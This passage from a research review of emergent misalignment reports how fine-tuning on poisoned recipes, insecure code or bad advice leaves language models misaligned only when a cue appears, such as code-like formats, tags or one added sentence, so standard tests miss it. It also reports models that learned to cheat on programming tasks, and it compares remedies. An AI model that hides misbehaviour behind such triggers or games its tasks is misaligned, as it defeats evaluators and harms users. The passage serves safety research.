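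A single misalignment score can also hide which behaviours the good data has corrected. Domingues and colleagues point out that most studies use about fifty questions or fewer, and that the results change with the questions, the judge and the scoring thresholds. Their benchmark has 3,202 items covering eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. Models with nearly the same overall score could have very different problems. Good data that halves the overall score might remove most of the dangerous advice but leave deception unchanged, which would not help a retailer worried about lies over warranties.

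## Corrections that hold only in some contexts

Even if the retailer adds enough good examples for its assistant to pass a standard misalignment test, the assistant may still misbehave when a customer mentions a warranty. The test would miss this because none of its questions mention one. Dubiński and colleagues looked for this pattern in models corrected either by mixing good data in with the harmful data or by training on good data afterwards. They asked eight standard open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck, each in its usual form and again with some feature of the harmful data added.

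### Poisonous fish recipes

In the first experiment, a recipe was poisonous if and only if it contained fish or seafood. For example, a recipe for baked cod lists crushed oleander leaves among the herbs, while the recipe for potato pierogi is safe. Poisonous recipes made up 10, 20 or 30% of the training data. The table shows three of the questions put to GPT-4o after training with 20% poisonous recipes.

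| Question | Usual version | Sea-themed version |
|---|---|---|
| Making a quick buck | 0% misaligned | 4.3% (in the maritime industry) |
| Choosing historical figures for a dinner party | 0% | 1.4% (a seafood dinner) |
| Feeling bored on a trip | 0% | 8.7% (a fishing trip) |

None of these questions asks for a recipe, so the exception covers far more than the harmful task. Broadly misaligned models tend to do worse on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, but this model did as well as the original GPT-4o, so a developer who ran both standard tests would have found nothing wrong.

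Misalignment on the sea-themed questions rose with the share of poisonous recipes. The main text reports no misaligned answers to the usual questions at any share, but the detailed results for GPT-4.1 include some even at 10%.

### Insecure code mixed with ordinary chat

The second experiment mixed insecure code with ordinary requests answered by GPT-4.1. The added feature was a system prompt, placed before the conversation, that instructed the model to fill in a template and write its answer as a Python string. The questions stayed the same, and the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers in this format.

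| Insecure code | Chat | GPT-4o: usual format | GPT-4o: code-like format | GPT-4.1: usual format | GPT-4.1: code-like format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | Below 0.4% | 22.3% | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | 10% | Below 0.4% | 25.0% | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |

How much additional chat reduces misalignment depends on the format. In the usual format, a 10% share of chat prevents nearly all misalignment, so adding more helps very little. In the code-like format, raising the share from 10% to 80% lowers GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers by only about a tenth and GPT-4.1's by little more than a quarter. A developer who tested only the usual format would choose a small share of chat. But no share in this range is safe in the code-like format, where even a mixture with only 5% insecure code produced some misaligned answers.

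Chat data also did more to prevent misalignment on standard questions than secure code had done for Wang and colleagues, whose models became misaligned when 75% of the data was insecure code. This fits the earlier argument that general data contradict the rule "be harmful everywhere" but not the narrow rule.

Averaging over the eight questions obscures differences between them. On one question, in which the user offers the model a single wish, GPT-4o's misalignment in the code-like format rose with the share of insecure code, peaked at an intermediate share and then fell. Dubiński and colleagues trained six models at each of three shares to check this, and the confidence intervals at the peak and the trough did not overlap. On other questions, misalignment appeared abruptly at some share. Someone who tested only the wish question at shares beyond the peak would conclude that adding insecure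 code makes a model safer. The cause of these patterns is unknown.

Other cues worked besides the Python string. Embedding a question in a template for a web application had a similar effect, and a note that the user was a professional Python programmer had a weaker one. The result also held for DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight model. In one version, the harmful data were bad security advice, and the cue was a request to explain things as if to a complete beginner, which any customer of a retailer could make.

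### Correction after the harmful training

A developer who discovers the problem late can add another round of training. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it further on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, misalignment on their standard questions had fallen to 0.1%, from a single ambiguous answer. (They give the total as 120 examples, although 35 × 4 is 140.) Training on correct health advice instead, which is a different domain, reduced misalignment to 0.5% after the same number of steps. So roughly one good example for every 50 bad ones restored, or nearly restored, standard behaviour.

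The model retrained on secure code was also less likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on health advice. Wang and colleagues suggest that good examples from the same domain reverse the original training, while those from another domain mainly stop it from generalising. In a broader set of tests, some misaligned behaviours had not returned to their original level after 180 steps.

Later work also found that many kinds of good data can repair a model's answers to general questions. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) paired 12 kinds of harmful data with 12 kinds of good data and found little misalignment after most pairings, however closely the two were related. Very fast repairs need checking, though. In *An Emergent Mirage*, recovery seemed to take only 40 good examples, but reply length explained most of this rapid recovery.

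Dubiński and colleagues repeated the repair by training GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 chat examples. They also tested it with the cue, a code-like format. After 10,000 examples, the model gave almost no misaligned answers in the usual format, but 0.41% of its answers in the code-like format were misaligned, about ten times the usual-format rate.

That ratio makes the remaining misalignment sound worse than it is, because both rates are very low. With eight questions, 100 answers to each and three training runs, 0.41% is about ten answers out of 2,400, and the rate in the usual format is about one. The 0.41% is also only about a sixtieth of the 25.0% left by the mixture with 10% chat. Later training therefore removed most of the misalignment in the code-like format as well as in the usual one. Some remained in the code-like format, since the original GPT-4o had a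 rate of zero. The pattern was the same with a different chat dataset, and DeepSeek-V3.1 was still more misaligned in the code-like format after about 43,000 chat examples.

Much more misalignment can remain when the corrective data are less like the tasks the model will eventually do. Dubiński and colleagues cite research at Anthropic on models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks during reinforcement learning. Safety training on chat-like prompts eliminated misalignment in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of the original misalignment remained in tests where the models acted as agents.

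### Interleaving compared with later correction

Chat data seem to reduce the hidden misalignment more when they come after the harmful data than when the two are mixed. Training on a mixture with 80% chat left 22.3% of answers misaligned in the code-like format. Training on chat after the harmful data left 0.41%, even though chat made up only about 63% of all the examples across both rounds. The training settings differed, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is very large.

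Converting the percentages to odds makes each method's effect easier to see. A rate of 20% means odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The last column of the table gives the odds of a misaligned answer with the cue divided by the odds without it. The figures for insecure code alone come from the original research on emergent misalignment, as Dubiński and colleagues report them.

| Training of GPT-4o | Usual format | Code-like prompts | Odds multiplied by |
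|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code only | 20% | 65% | 7 |
| 20% insecure code, 80% chat | Below 0.4% | 22.3% | More than 70 |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 chat examples | About 0.04% | 0.41% | About 10 |

Interleaving chat seems to have sharpened the distinction between coding and everything else. The rate of misaligned answers was below 0.4% in the usual format but 22.3% in the code-like one. If interleaving had reduced the odds of every misaligned answer by the same factor, the last column would have stayed near 7, and the code-like rate would have been below about 3%. Later training reduced misalignment in both formats by similar factors. These multipliers are approximate, because the earlier research used different code-like prompts and the last multiplier depends on a single answer in the usual format.

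The difference arises because the model learns a rule with an exception. Throughout training on the mixture, it has to predict both insecure code and good chat. The rule "be harmful when the prompt looks like coding, and good otherwise" fits both, and each new batch of insecure code strengthens the exception. Dubiński and colleagues describe misalignment as having two components, one general and one tied to context, with good data mainly reducing the general one. The correction replaces one unwanted rule with another, much as a small proportion of counterexamples could move a classifier to a new shortcut.

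A later round of training no longer rewards the exception. The chat data contain few prompts that look like the harmful ones, so they don't train against it either, but it can still fade as other unused abilities do. Souly and colleagues saw the same fading when clean fine-tuning removed almost all of a behaviour that had depended on a rare cue.

### Exceptions without any good data

If models learn from good data to limit misalignment to certain contexts, models trained without good data should be equally misaligned in every context. In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, Saxena (2026) tested this by training three models only on harmful medical advice. Every prompt ended with an instruction to put the answer between a start tag and an end tag. The table shows how often the models gave misaligned answers to general questions.

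| Model | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.0% | 22.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.2% | 13.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.0% | 12.2% |

The models had learned an exception without being trained on any good examples. Adding the dataset's good medical answers, without the tags, hardly changed the results, which were 0.2–0.5% without the instruction and 11.8–21.8% with it.

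The exception depended on the meaning of the instruction more than its exact words. One Qwen model gave misaligned answers 21.8% of the time with the original wording, and 11.2% and 10.0% of the time with two paraphrases. Another Qwen model was trained on bad advice paired with an instruction to begin every answer with "it looks like a duck". Changing the phrase to "it quacks like a duck" raised misalignment from 17.5% to 23.8%.

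So a model can learn an exception without good data. One explanation is that the original model already behaves well, which provides the contrast with the harmful examples. Training never includes a prompt without the tags, so it may give the model little pressure to change its behaviour on such prompts. Because a conspicuous instruction accompanies every harmful answer, the model may easily learn to link the change to that instruction.

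Saxena's conclusion that mixing plays no role in creating the boundary goes too far, because without the instruction these models had almost no misalignment for good data to remove. Risky financial advice would be a better test. After training on it without good data, the three models gave 6.25–16.25% misaligned answers without the instruction and 21.25–40% with it. Saxena attributes the weaker separation to the overlap between finance and general knowledge. GPT-4o trained on insecure code alone also gave misaligned answers to 20% of ordinary prompts, and adding chat data made the boundary sharper. The two sets of results are compatible if a distinctive context can create an exception by itself and good data can reduce misalignment outside that context.

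### Replications with one added sentence

In *ContextLift*, Mai and Kaczér (2026) tested the pattern in Qwen2.5-7B, using a single sentence about the user's situation as the cue. For example, before asking how to make a quick buck, the user might mention that they are changing some administrator passwords. Kaczér also led the earlier work in which a small amount of general data removed most misalignment on standard questions.

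The table shows the rate of misaligned answers without and with such a cue, after training on 5,400 examples of bad advice. The figures in brackets are odds multipliers. The last row is for a remedy described below.

| Added to the bad advice | Security | Law | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36.0% → 63.4% (3) | 37.7% → 69.5% (4) | 34.4% → 75.3% (6) |
| 1,080 general examples | 1.9% → 18.9% (12) | 2.9% → 41.9% (24) | 5.6% → 58.2% (23) |
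| 540 general examples, plus 540 copies with a sentence of context | 1.2% → 2.6% (2) | 1.7% → 6.1% (4) | 6.0% → 12.8% (2) |

General data again reduced misalignment much more on the usual questions than on the cued ones, and the multipliers rose by a factor of about four to six. An unrelated sentence, such as one about sorting recipe cards, had much less effect, with rates of 1.1% for the security model, 1.7% for the legal model and 11.7% for the medical model. The effect therefore depended mainly on what the sentence was about.

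The pattern also appeared when the bad advice was a small minority. With 600 bad examples among 5,400 ordinary conversations, about 2% of answers to the usual questions were misaligned, but the cue raised this to between 11.5% and 22.0%. Adding 1,200 general examples to these mixtures helped only slightly.

The result also replicated with the fish recipes, although the model didn't separate the contexts as cleanly as the training data did. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, the model gave misaligned answers to the usual questions 5.4% of the time. The rate was 17.8% after a sentence about the sea and 25.3% after one about cooking, even though 80% of the recipes in training were safe.

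The insecure code result did not replicate in Qwen2.5-7B. Insecure code barely misaligned the model even without any good data, so there was little misalignment for a mixture to hide. The evidence for the result comes from GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1.

Whether a corrected behaviour returns in a new context may depend on how closely the model's internal activations resemble those from the training context. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) examined inoculation prompting, another remedy that can leave a model misaligned when a particular cue is present. Prompts that brought back more of the suppressed behaviour produced activations closer to those of the training context, and this similarity predicted a prompt's effect better than textual similarity did. The measure could help developers choose test prompts, but only if they already know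 which data are harmful.

### Good answers in the harmful context

General data do not remove the exception because they contain no examples of good answers in the harmful context. The retailer's data lack examples in which a user mentions a warranty but asks for something else, such as a birthday message for a colleague, and gets an ordinary helpful reply. Such examples would contradict the rule "misbehave when a warranty comes up".

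Mai and Kaczér found a way to make such examples automatically, even if the developer doesn't know which data are harmful:

1. The program takes the opening sentences of random prompts in the fine-tuning data, up to the first sentence that contains a request.
2. It copies a general example and, in most cases, puts one of these openings in front of the user's question. In the rest, it puts the opening at the end.
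3. It leaves the good answer unchanged.
4. It trains on equal numbers of copies and originals, keeping the total amount of added data the same.

One copy combines a sentence about worrying security alerts with a question about a cartoon character's Instagram account. These copies removed most of the misalignment on cued questions (last row of the previous table). The odds multipliers returned to about the level of a model with no added data, or lower, so the copies also removed the extra separation that general data had created.

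Duplicating the general examples had no effect, which rules out repetition as the cause. Openings taken from everyday conversations, unrelated to the bad advice, produced about three quarters of the benefit. They may teach the model to answer the request rather than the accompanying sentence. In most of the remaining misaligned answers, the model gave bad advice on the topic the user had mentioned in passing.

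Fairly few copies can be enough. In preliminary tests, copies from an earlier version made up 25, 50 or 75% of the added security data, and the rate on cued questions was 2.3%, 1.5% and 1.3% respectively. The smallest share was about 270 copies, or 4% of the whole mixture. Nobody tested fewer, so the point at which the benefit disappears is unknown. The method lowered performance on four harmless tasks by at most 1.3 points.

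The copies didn't stop the models from giving bad advice on questions within the subject, where misalignment stayed between 92.9% and 98.6%. The retailer's assistant would write a good birthday message for a customer with a warranty, but would still lie to anyone who asked about the warranty. To correct that, the fine-tuning mixture needs good answers to the harmful questions.

Epifano (2026), in *Correct, Don't Delete*, fine-tuned a model on a mixture of equal parts bad medical advice and ordinary chat. He either deleted some of the bad answers or replaced them with correct answers to the same prompts, and trained for the same number of steps in each case. Without either change, 28.5% of the model's answers to general questions were misaligned.

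| Bad answers changed | Deleted | Replaced |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.4% | 24.8% |
| 25% | 26.8% | 19.5% |
| 50% | 26.3% | 14.1% |

Deleting half the bad answers made almost no difference, while correcting them halved misalignment. Deletion leaves fewer medical answers, nearly all of them still bad, whereas correction makes half of them good. This suggests that the share of bad answers within their own context matters more than their number. The 3,425 deleted examples would therefore have been far more useful with corrected answers. However, Epifano tested only standard questions, so the figures don't show what happens to an exception.

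Corrections on the same subject as the harmful data also worked better than general chat when the model was already misaligned. A short round of training on corrected medical answers left 12.5 points less misalignment than the same amount of general chat. Correct answers to other medical questions did about as well as corrections of the original answers. A developer who knows the subject of the harmful data but can't find the individual examples could therefore write correct answers to new questions on that subject.

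Good answers can remove an exception only if the prompt indicates when to give them. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, trained models on data with an unwanted trait, such as answering in capital letters, under a prompt that asked for the trait. They then replaced up to half of those answers with clean ones under the same prompt. The trait declined roughly in line with the share of unwanted answers that remained, but was still considerable. Nothing in the prompt distinguished the clean cases from the others, so the models roughly reproduced the proportions in the data. Mai and Kaczér's copies had the same context as the harmful data but different requests, so the model could separate the two.

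A developer who knows the exact cue can also correct the model by training it on its own good answers. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) recorded the answers that inoculated models gave without the cue, then trained the models to give the same answers with it. Misalignment when the cue was present fell to nearly zero in three models of 8 to 32 billion parameters, and paraphrases of the cue also lost most of their effect. The test was small, with five answers to each of eight questions.

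Moving good answers into new contexts can also be risky. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) describes models that learned answers suited to one context and then gave them in another where they were harmful. Mai and Kaczér's method keeps each answer the same whatever sentence it adds, which is safe for a question about a cartoon character but would be less safe if the added sentence mentioned diabetes and the question asked for a dessert.

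The method also covers only the cues it can copy from the prompts. It found no usable openings in a dataset of contract clauses, and it reproduces a required answer format only if the prompts contain one. Because insecure code had so little effect on Qwen2.5-7B, Mai and Kaczér could not test the method on the exception that GPT-4o learned for answers written as Python strings.
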